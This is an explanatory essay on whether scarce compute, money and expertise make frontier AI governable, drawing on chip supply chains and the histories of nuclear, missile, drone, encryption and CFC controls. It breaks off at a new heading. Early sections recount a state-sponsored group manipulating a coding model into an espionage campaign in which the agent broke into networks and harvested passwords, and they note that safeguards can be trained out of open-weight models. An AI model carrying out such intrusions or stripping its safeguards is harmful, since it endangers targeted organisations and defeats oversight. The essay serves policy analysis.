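# Does the scarcity of chips, money and expertise make frontier AI easier to govern than cheap technologies?

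## The claim and what a frontier AI system needs

A frontier model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. In late 2026 the term covers the newest models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Building one takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, a great deal of money and engineers with rare skills, which few organisations can bring together. Some researchers in AI governance, the study of how laws, norms and institutions can steer the development and use of AI, think this scarcity helps governments. In their view, a state can more easily supervise a technology that a few large firms make with equipment that is hard to hide than one that any competent programmer can copy at home, such as encryption software.

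In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) argued that as long as extra computing power keeps producing better models, a small number of developers will probably make the most capable ones, and governments can govern those developers through the computing power they need. They conceded that scientific progress makes any given level of capability cheaper to reach. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the case more fully in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Several of the nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, and in a summary for general readers, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that this gave people good reason to suspect a bias towards AI developers.

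*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes two events that make the question urgent. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had manipulated its coding system into running an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organisations. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told the company to obtain a licence before supplying its two most advanced models to any foreign person anywhere. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. The espionage campaign is a reason to want control over such systems, and the licence order is evidence that a government can have it, at least over a company in its own country. If that control lasts, governments have time to learn about these systems and write rules for them, but if it is weakening, they must use it soon or put their effort elsewhere,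 such as into defending the networks these systems can attack.

### Models, weights and training

A model is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its behaviour depends on its weights, also called parameters, which are billions or trillions of numbers set during training. In the main stage of training a language model, the developer's computers use the model to predict the next token in a stretch of text. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The computers compare the prediction with the real text, adjust every weight slightly to make the right answer likelier, and repeat this for trillions of tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on one of its model families, calls this stage pre-training. In a shorter stage called post-training, the developer tunes the model to follow instructions and to do particular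 things well, such as writing code. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference.

Sastry and colleagues list data, algorithms (the methods for processing the data) and computing power, or compute, as the three technical inputs to frontier AI. Skilled people are the fourth input, since they produce and combine the other three. Compute comes from specialised chips. *What you need to know about AI chips*, from the research nonprofit Epoch AI, gives a release price of $34,000 for one well-known model, Nvidia's H100 of 2022. A single company, TSMC of Taiwan, fabricates nearly all of the leading chips.

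Researchers measure a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations in it. One operation, an addition or a multiplication, is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. (The similar-looking FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations a chip performs each second.) For language models a simple rule gives the total to a good approximation. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, uses it to compare a dozen models:

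training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer performs per weight for each training token. Processing the token takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about 4 more.

Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024, makes a good illustration because Meta published the numbers. It is well behind the frontier now. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

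6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta reported the same figure. An H100 that sustains 400 trillion operations a second, a realistic rate for a well-run job, would need about 3,000 years to perform that many operations. Sixteen thousand H100s would need about ten weeks, and at the release price they would cost about $540 million, not counting buildings, electricity or staff. A project of that size is difficult to finance quietly or to hide.

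OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest training compute estimate that Our World in Data lists, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or roughly 25 times the Llama figure. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training has grown about 3.5-fold a year. These figures are uncertain because developers of closed models often disclose neither parameters nor tokens, so Epoch AI has to estimate compute from hardware, cost or even test scores. Epoch AI grades its estimates, and according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a "confident" estimate may be off by a factor of 3 in either direction and a "speculative" one by a factor of 31. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, the rule should count only the active weights.

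### Running a model, publishing it and letting it act

Running a model, known as inference, takes far less computation than training it, and much of the dispute depends on this difference. By the same counting, Llama 3.1-405B performs about 2 operations per weight for each token it produces, or 8.1 × 10¹¹, so an answer of a thousand tokens takes about 8 × 10¹⁴. Training the model took as much computation as nearly 50 billion such answers. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run, and that the weights of the top open models fill about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Sastry and colleagues point out that popular models need thousands of chips for inference, and that most of the world's AI compute already goes to running models rather than training them. A company that wants a mass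 market therefore still depends on large data centres, but a small group that wants one copy for its own purposes does not. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that a full attempt by a leading public model at a simulated attack on a company network cost about £65.

Whether such a group can have its own copy depends on whether the developer releases the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps them, and customers send their requests to computers run by the developer or a cloud company. The provider can watch for misuse, suspend an account or, as in June 2026, turn off the whole service. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights and, with enough chips, run the model without permission and train away its safeguards. Open-weight models include Llama 3.1-405B, DeepSeek's R1 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

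An "autonomous system" here is not limited to weapons and means an AI model acting as an agent, which carries out a long task by itself, using tools and software, with little human direction. One example is the system in the espionage campaign, which looked for weaknesses in the targets' networks, broke in, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data, while its operators stepped in only at a few decision points. Woodward and Rogoyski put its share of the tactical work at 80 to 90 per cent. They also record that the software around the model was unsophisticated and mostly free to download. Since what turns a capable model into an agent is cheap and widespread, if anything about autonomous systems is scarce enough to govern, it is the underlying model.

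### Four things "govern" can mean

A government that wants to govern frontier AI may have any of four aims: to know what developers are building, to slow or stop them, to let them proceed on conditions (for example, that they test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it), or to decide who can use the finished system. Sastry and colleagues instead use three categories: visibility (knowing who builds and uses what), allocation (influencing who gets compute and for which projects) and enforcement (making people keep to the rules). Allocation and enforcement can each serve several of the four aims, so the list of four is more useful for judging what a particular measure achieves.

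Leverage over one of these does not necessarily bring leverage over another. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to notify the US government when they trained models above a certain size and to share their safety test results. It gave officials information but no power to block a model. American controls on selling advanced chips to China may slow Chinese developers, but they give Washington very little information about what those developers train on the chips they already have. The licence order of June 2026 determined who could use two models but did not stop Anthropic from training the next one.

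A government can sometimes use one kind of leverage to gain another. When Anthropic restored foreign customers' access to the more widely used of its two models on 1 July 2026, the model had tighter guardrails, so control over access seems to have let the government set a condition on the product. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues more generally that a state must monitor large data centres to be certain that nobody is training a forbidden model, and that it needs largely the same monitoring whether it wants to steer AI development, slow it or halt it. His argument is persuasive for training but does not extend to use, because monitoring large data centres will not detect somebody running a downloaded model on a handful of chips.

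### The argument in five premises

Writers on the subject seldom lay out the whole chain of reasoning. It takes five premises to get from expensive chips to easier governance:

1. Frontier AI systems need scarce inputs: advanced chips, a great deal of money and rare expertise.
2. This scarcity leaves the inputs, and the finished systems, in few hands.
3. Governments can see the inputs, count them and withhold them.
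4. Governments can make the few holders comply.
5. Dangerous capabilities stay with those few holders long enough for the leverage to matter.

It would follow that governments can govern frontier AI more easily than technologies that are cheap to make and copy. This conclusion is comparative, so it could be true even if frontier AI is very hard to govern, as long as cheap technologies are harder.

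Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. But the premise that AI needs scarce inputs applies only to general-purpose models at the frontier. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than human experts can. Its developers used less than 10²³ FLOP, under a hundredth of what went into a large language model of its day. The three note that a specialised model of that size with a dangerous skill would escape any control aimed at giant training runs.

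*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how scarce inputs lead to few holders of frontier AI. High fixed costs favour firms that can pay for large projects themselves or reserve chips years ahead. Those firms then build better models, attract more customers and spend the revenue on the next round of hardware. Five companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Premise 2 makes claims about both inputs and finished systems, but the evidence about inputs does not establish the claim about finished systems. Unlike a chip, a model is a file that can be copied, so it stays with a few holders only while all of them keep it private and secure.

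Premise 3, that governments can see, count and withhold the inputs, fits chips much better than expertise. Chips are physical objects that occupy large buildings and draw a lot of power. Sastry and colleagues concede that talent is hard to measure, and that civil liberties rightly limit what a state may do about where people work and what they think about. Scarce money and expertise help keep the number of developers small, while chips give governments something to control. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the feasibility of hardware controls depends on chip manufacturing staying as concentrated as it is.

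Premise 4 is about politics. A regulator with only five companies to watch can find them all, but companies large enough to build frontier AI can also resist regulation. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) identifies the main obstacle as the poor fit between states' authority and the power of private firms, which decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. The firms that make the most capable models are in the United States and China, so those two governments have companies they can command, while most other governments can only negotiate with a supplier.

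What counts as "long enough" in premise 5 depends on which of the four powers a government wants to use. The June 2026 order took effect within days. A treaty between rival countries might need devices that take years to develop, such as chips with built-in meters that record how much computation they have done. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that these would need 18 months to 4 years of research, then another 4 years before enough of the new chips were in use. A head start of a few months could be ample for holding back a release while software companies repair the flaws a new model can find, but it would be too short for a treaty that depends on hardware nobody has built.

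The main counterargument is to premise 5. A critic can accept that training a frontier model is enormously expensive, that few firms can do it and that governments can pressure those firms, but still deny that this controls the capability for long. On this view, some developer, perhaps in another country, publishes the weights of a model nearly as good, and anyone with a few chips can then run it and remove its safeguards. Meanwhile, researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute, until groups that could never have afforded to train the original can train an equivalent. Barnett rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. If enough capability spreads in this way, frontier AI eventually resembles encryption software. The critic concludes that governments have leverage only over the newest models and lose control of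 older ones, which may still be dangerous enough to matter. Barnett concludes from much the same facts that governments should act while they still have leverage.

Heim, Anderljung and Belfield replied to the point about falling costs that it matters whether the danger depends on relative or absolute capability. Where the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else, control over the few leading developers remains valuable however cheap last year's models become. Finding flaws in software may be partly like this, since defenders with a better model can find and repair the flaws before attackers with a worse one exploit them. The reply is much weaker where the danger begins at a fixed level of skill. A model that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon would still be dangerous even if a stronger model existed in a guarded data centre.

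## How scarce and cheap technologies have been governed

Past cases only partly support the idea that scarcity makes a technology governable. Nuclear weapons and encryption software roughly fit the pattern we would expect, with governments doing well with costly technologies and badly with cheap ones. But in 1946 the United States, then the only country with the atomic bomb, could not get the Soviet Union to accept international control of nuclear technology. Forty years later governments agreed to phase out CFCs, refrigerants that sold for a dollar or two a kilogram, and they largely succeeded.

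### Uranium and plutonium

The United States spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. More than 80 per cent of the money went on plants for making enriched uranium and plutonium, the two materials that can sustain the explosion. Only about 4 per cent went to Los Alamos, the laboratory where scientists designed the weapons. Nuclear controls concentrate on the materials because they cost far more to produce than the weapons cost to design. Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form a bomb needs. Fuel for most nuclear power stations contains 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons usually contain about 90 per cent. Raising the percentage, known as enrichment, takes a large and specialised plant, so a country with a bomb design still cannot build a weapon unless it has such a plant or plutonium.

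Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons kept them and the other members promised never to acquire any. In exchange those members got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would work towards disarmament. The treaty contains the commitments and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks them, a division of labour that *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends as a model for AI. The checking is largely bookkeeping. Inspectors track all the nuclear material in a country, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes, and use seals and cameras to reveal tampering between visits. For each plant they calculate:

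material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a discrepancy in a nuclear material inventory is larger than measurement error can explain, someone may have taken material. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium, as roughly enough for one bomb, so inspectors know how big a discrepancy matters.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India's first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful work. Exporting countries responded by founding the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export controls. Pakistan enriched its uranium with centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands.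 North Korea joined the treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq ran a secret programme while it was a member, and inspectors uncovered it only after the 1991 Gulf War, because until then they had mostly visited the sites Iraq declared.

Cost did not stop these governments, even that of North Korea, one of the poorest countries in the world. But it did confine the problem to governments, and it usually gave other countries years of warning. Sastry and colleagues point out that nobody has committed an act of nuclear terrorism in nearly 80 years, and they give the controls some of the credit. Partial credit seems right, because American pressure on allies such as West Germany and South Korea, and promises to defend them, also kept countries from building bombs. Enforcement is the weak point. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that it depends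 on the political will of states that may have other priorities. The IAEA's board can refer a violator to the UN Security Council, where any of the five recognised nuclear powers can veto action.

### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt to control the bomb came when the technology was at its scarcest. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to reactors. No country would be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its own bombs, but only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy the weapons first and discuss control afterward. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took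 effect.

Historians still argue about whether either side was serious. Either way, its nuclear monopoly gave the United States little leverage over the Soviet Union, the one country whose agreement it needed. Soviet leaders thought the plan would open their territory to inspectors at once and leave them without a bomb while the Americans kept theirs for an unspecified time.

American officials also overestimated how long the scarcity would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb, partly because the United States and Britain had been buying up the world's high-grade uranium ore. But Soviet miners found ore in Central Asia and eastern Europe, spies supplied the design of an American bomb, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. This episode suggests that it is hard to predict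 how many years a chokepoint will hold a rival back.

The current system of nuclear controls came later and grew slowly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts that the IAEA's first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. By the time the NPT opened for signature, five countries had tested nuclear weapons.

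### Large missiles and small drones

Flying weapons allow a more direct comparison, because one set of rules covers both large and small ones and restricts the large ones more. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) began in 1987, when seven rich countries agreed to restrict exports of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. It now has 35 members. Its strictest rules cover rockets and drones that can carry 500 kg, about the weight of a crude nuclear warhead, at least 300 km. Members start from a strong presumption against exporting these, and they never export the factories that make them. They have more freedom to export parts with civilian uses and less capable systems. The regime is not a treaty, and by its own account it puts no legal obligation on members and has no system for verifying what they do.

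The regime seems to have achieved something despite being so weak. Argentina, Egypt and Iraq abandoned a joint missile called Condor II, which the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* lists among the programmes the regime slowed or stopped. According to a more sceptical analysis, also from the Arms Control Association, the embargo was only a contributing factor even in the best examples. Brockmann, Bromley and Héau (2022), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Crossroads*, found that missile technology had spread to more states and to armed groups since 1987. They also found that decisions, which need every member's consent, had become harder to reach after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, since both countries are members. The regime also had a diplomatic drawback, as South Korea, a close American ally, turned to Russia for help with space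 rockets, according to CSIS's *Revising Missile Controls Is Necessary to Help Allies*.

Since then the pressure has come from competition rather than falling prices. In September 2025 the United States announced that it would review exports of large military drones as it reviews exports of fighter aircraft, which avoids the regime's presumption that such exports will be refused. An American official said the alternative was to leave the market to Turkey, which is a member of the regime, and China, which is not (Kuramitsu, 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*).

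At the cheap end, a Ukrainian drone costing about $400 destroyed a Russian helicopter worth $19 million, Chiu (2026) reported in *Ukraine Kills Russia’s $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone*. In July 2026, President Zelensky said Ukraine produces 10 million drones a year, according to Struck-Feshchenko (2026) in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*. A drone like the $400 one carries a few kilograms for perhaps a few dozen kilometres, far below the missile regime's limits. Comparing small drones with large missiles is therefore an imperfect test, because governments never tried to keep the drones out of other countries' hands as they did the missiles. They had little reason to think they could, since farmers and film crews fly similar machines and many of the parts come from consumer electronics. Governments mostly regulate how people fly small drones. For example,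 American hobbyists must register any drone that weighs more than 250 g, which deters careless owners but not attackers.

Cheap drones have a chokepoint in their parts. In 2022 Ukraine depended almost entirely on Chinese components for its military drones. It has since cut that dependence drastically, but some Chinese parts remain hard to replace in the numbers and at the price it needs (Fulco, *Ukraine Cuts Chinese Drone Dependence, But Critical Gaps Remain*, October 2026). In October 2026 China announced that exporters would need licences for drones, critical components, software and technology above certain technical thresholds (DIGITIMES, *China tightens drone export controls, extending restrictions to critical components, technologies*, 2026). The rules, which took effect on 18 November, cover parts that Russia uses in its Iranian-designed Shahed attack drones (The Moscow Times, *China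 Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia*, 2026). China can therefore put pressure on both sides in the war by restricting parts for machines that cost a few hundred dollars each. It is too early to know how much difference the new rules will make, but Ukraine's experience suggests that the pressure weakens as buyers find other suppliers.

### Encryption

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only somebody with the right key, a string of bits, can read it. An attacker with no better method has to try the possible keys one by one, so each added bit doubles the attacker's work but adds almost none for the user. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and generally let companies export mass-market software only with keys of up to 40 bits. There are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible 40-bit keys, and in 1995 a French researcher with about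 120 workstations found the right one in eight days. The U.S. version of the Netscape browser used 128-bit keys, which multiplies the number of possible keys by 2⁸⁸, or about 3 × 10²⁶.

The export rules could not stop people from copying encryption software. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program with strong encryption, and it soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years but dropped the case without charging him. Supporters printed the program's source code as books, which the export rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to recreate the software. A federal judge held in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the US Constitution. Software companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and in January 2000 the government lifted most of the restrictions.

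American export controls on encryption partly worked, though people often describe them as a complete failure. For most of the 1990s, ordinary users abroad had the weak versions of American browsers because Netscape and Microsoft obeyed the rules. The controls worked for years on a few large companies with products to sell, but did almost nothing to stop a program that somebody was giving away. They also did lasting harm to security. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could make many websites and browsers fall back on the weak export-grade keys, because developers had never removed support for them.

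### CFCs and synthetic DNA

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, safe to handle and present in hundreds of millions of refrigerators and spray cans. They also destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. They were manageable because few companies made them. The United States had five producers, and one of them, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 therefore regulates supply. It defines each country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so officials can monitor factories and ports without having to inspect refrigerators. Rich countries ended production for nearly all uses by 1996 and poorer countries by 2010.

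The protocol also made joining attractive. Members restrict trade in CFCs with non-members, and rich members pay into a fund that helps poorer ones convert their factories. DuPont had opposed regulation, but it expected to sell substitutes at higher prices and came to support a phase-out. There was some cheating. Smugglers brought CFCs into the United States in the 1990s, and after 2012 emissions of one banned gas began to rise again. Scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China by measuring the air at monitoring stations in neighbouring countries, and emissions then fell. Very few controls can be checked like this, without anyone's permission to enter a site.

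DNA synthesis is a harder case. Companies make DNA to order for laboratories, and the price has fallen from several dollars per base (one letter of the genetic code) around 2000 to less than ten cents. The companies can screen orders by comparing each sequence with those of known pathogens and checking who the customer is. The larger ones founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed to screen, and its members account for around 80 per cent of the world's capacity by their own estimate. But screening costs money, so a company that skips it can undercut the others, and for most of this period few countries required it. In a test that MIT researchers described in 2024, 36 of 38 providers shipped orders that careful screening should have stopped. Laboratories can also now buy benchtop machines that make DNA, and what they make goes unscreened unless the manufacturer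 builds screening into the machine. Because there are few providers, governments could control the technology through them, but so far they have done so only in part.

### Vaynman and Volpe's explanation

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe offer an alternative to price as the reason states manage to limit some weapons and not others. Nearly every military technology has a civilian counterpart. A state that agrees to a limit wants to be sure that its rival is not cheating, but it does not want inspectors to learn its other secrets. The difficulty of doing both depends on two properties of the technology. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. The second, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors must look more closely when the uses are hard to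 tell apart, and they learn more of the state's other secrets by doing so if the technology is widely used.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Few obstacles (long-range rockets since 1970) | Agreements with little or no inspection (warships, aircraft) |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Agreements need intrusive inspection (nuclear technology) | "Dead zone" with almost no workable agreements (cyber weapons, drones since 2006) |

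Nuclear technology illustrates the theory. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside to check what it is doing. But nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy, and an inspector there learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they meant nuclear ones. Inspection could also make an attack on West Germany less likely by reassuring Moscow that the country was not building a bomb.

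The best evidence against price as the main explanation comes from long-range missiles and satellites, which stayed extremely expensive while the chances of agreeing to limit them changed. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so American officials wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch centres. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed limits. Satellites became harder to limit. In 1967 the superpowers agreed not to station nuclear weapons in orbit, confident that they could spot a violation. Later spacecraft could dock with a satellite either to repair it or to wreck it, and armies and businesses came to depend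 on satellites for many purposes. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

Price still matters in Vaynman and Volpe's theory, because they measure integration partly by the cost of each additional unit. Cheap technologies spread into more uses, which makes inspection riskier. Drones are their clearest example. They classify drones up to 2006 as easy to recognise, and find an agreement that limited them. After 2006, commercial competition made small drones cheap, common and similar to military ones, and they find no such agreement. On this account, low cost harms governance mainly by spreading a technology widely. An agreement can still limit a cheap weapon that is easy to recognise, such as a machine gun.

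The two authors tested the theory on 24 technologies over 29 periods. They judged that 23 of the periods strongly support it, one supports it moderately and five are neutral, but they did the scoring themselves. They score chemical weapons and modern biological weapons the same on both properties, as hard to recognise and as having few military uses but many civilian ones, yet they put only biological weapons in the dead zone. This matches the outcomes, since the chemical weapons treaty has intrusive inspections and the biological weapons treaty has none, but the two properties do not explain the difference. The theory also covers only agreements between states about weapons, and a technology that is hopeless for arms control may be easy to regulate at home. Motor vehicles, for example, are in the dead zone, but every government registers cars and licenses drivers.

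Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to land in the dead zone because military and civilian systems will look alike and states will refuse to reveal algorithms that run through their whole economy. They suggest that governments agree on how to use such technologies instead of trying to limit who has them. Their argument is a serious objection to any treaty that bans military AI and permits the civilian kind. It is weaker against a limit on every training run above a certain size, because inspectors would not have to tell military from civilian runs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a similar argument by the researcher Mauricio Baker, who thinks verification could be manageable if it focuses on chips. Disclosure would still be a problem. Sastry and colleagues concede that, with current techniques, countries would probably find it unacceptably intrusive to have others monitor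 what their computers are running.

### Compute and uranium

The idea of treating chips like nuclear material comes from a comparison in an appendix by Sastry and colleagues. Miners dig up uranium ore, a mill turns it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and an enrichment plant turns that into reactor fuel or bomb material. Similarly, a factory turns raw materials into chips, and a data centre uses the chips to train a model that may be harmless or dangerous. Both processes are slow and expensive, and governments can monitor some of their stages. Both can also be measured, enrichment by the percentage of uranium-235 and training by the amount of computation. Chips look easier to govern in one respect, because some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company, while each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list of goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses has between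 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a chip, unlike uranium, does the processing rather than being processed, so it is more like a centrifuge, and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant. A kilogram of enriched uranium goes into one reactor or one bomb, but a chip that has finished training a permitted model can start on a forbidden one the next day. Inspectors therefore need some evidence of what chips have been doing as well as where they are. Chips also give off no radiation, so customs officers cannot find them with the detectors that help them find uranium, and inspectors have no equivalent of the physical measurements that tell them what a uranium sample contains.

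The most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI is that a finished model can be copied. Nuclear controls survive leaks of information because every bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium, which somebody who steals a design still has to make. Sastry and colleagues find no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of a model's weights, because whoever copies them gets the finished model without paying to train it. A leak of the weights therefore gives away most or all of what is needed to use the model as a weapon.

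*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* also discusses the political objection that key states agreed on the scale of the nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree about frontier AI today. The objection is fair, though in 1946 both superpowers knew what the bomb could do and still failed to reach an agreement. Sastry and colleagues observe that the nuclear system grew out of decades of crises, and they want governments to act earlier this time, before powerful weights are widely available. That would require the kind of early agreement that nuclear diplomats failed to reach.

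### What does the work besides price

These cases are too few and too different to isolate a single cause, but some explanations fit them better than price does. Control has worked best where production includes a necessary step that few organisations can perform. Expensive technologies usually have such a step, which is why cost looks like the cause. For CFCs, the step was production in chemical plants. DNA synthesis has one as long as laboratories order from a limited number of companies. Strong encryption had none, since a single programmer could write it. For frontier AI, the step is manufacturing advanced chips.

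Controlling a scarce production step limits only things that have to go through that step every time one is made. Each new refrigerator needed more gas and each new bomb needs more uranium, so closing a factory that supplies either one limits how many there can be. PGP, an encryption program, could be copied without a factory. A frontier model is closer to uranium while its developer keeps the weights secure, but closer to PGP once they are public, however expensive it was to train.

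Those subject to controls also need a reason to comply. Members of the NPT got civilian nuclear technology, poorer members of the Montreal Protocol got money, and DuPont had substitutes to sell. The encryption rules gave American software companies nothing in return for lost sales, and the companies fought them. The Baruch Plan would have required the Soviet Union to accept inspections immediately, while the United States would disarm at some later date. A government can impose conditions on companies in its own territory without offering them much. Between countries, the controls that lasted usually came with a bargain, pressure from a stronger state, or both, even when the technology was scarce.

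## Who holds the chips, the money and the expertise

An input can be scarce, meaning that it costs a great deal; concentrated, meaning that few people make or hold it; or indispensable, meaning that nothing else will do the job. Each of these properties can occur without the other two. A large hospital costs hundreds of millions of dollars to build, but thousands of organisations own one, and most patients could go to another. CFCs were cheap and replaceable, but only a few companies made them. Data centres cannot run without electricity, but it costs a few cents per kilowatt-hour and thousands of companies generate it.

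The record of older technologies suggests that a government can withhold an input effectively only if the input is both concentrated and indispensable. Premise 1 is about cost and premise 2 is about concentration. Neither establishes that the inputs are indispensable, so both could be true even if a determined developer could find a way around the few holders.

### The chip supply chain

Chip-making depends on lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The densest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that use it. Export controls keep these machines out of China, so SMIC, the leading Chinese chip manufacturer, uses an older kind and has to print some layers in several passes, which is slower and costs more. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square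 millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI does not expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

TSMC took 75 per cent of the revenue of companies that make chips to other firms' designs in the third quarter of 2026, according to the market research firm Counterpoint Research. Samsung came second with 6.4 per cent and SMIC third. These figures cover every kind of chip, and TSMC's share of advanced AI chips is higher. TSMC does have rivals. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) records that Intel and Samsung both brought chips of the newest "2-nanometre" generation to market before TSMC did. But those were processors for laptops and phones, and Counterpoint Research thinks Samsung must raise the share of its chips that work before it can win many orders for advanced chips.

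AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix had 50 per cent of this market in the second quarter of 2026 and Samsung 33 per cent, according to Counterpoint Research figures that SamMobile (2026) reported. The American company Micron supplies most of the rest. Samsung's share had risen from 21 per cent in the previous quarter, so buyers can switch quickly between the three suppliers.

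Chinese chip designers have much less choice. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, raised its share of the DRAM market from 4 to 10 per cent in a year, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*. HBM is built from DRAM, the ordinary form of memory, but CXMT makes little HBM. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, used only Chinese HBM, its output of computing power could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

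Nvidia leads in chip design, but it is not indispensable. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and Anthropic rents both TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts different chips to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of an Nvidia H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. By this measure, Google's TPUs equaled almost 4 million H100s at the end of 2025, about a fifth of the world's AI computing power. However, TSMC manufactures TPUs and Trainium chips as well as Nvidia's, so a customer who leaves Nvidia for Google or Amazon still depends on TSMC.

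Huawei is the main alternative for a country that cannot rely on TSMC. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so their combined computing power is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Its best chip of 2026 has about half the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's H100 of 2022. Even Huawei has relied on foreign suppliers. People who took apart its leading chip of 2025 found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

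Epoch AI judges that Chinese developers prefer Western chips when they can get them, but can train models on inferior Chinese chips at a higher cost. Western chips therefore seem necessary for building as much computing power as the United States has, but not for training a single good model.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

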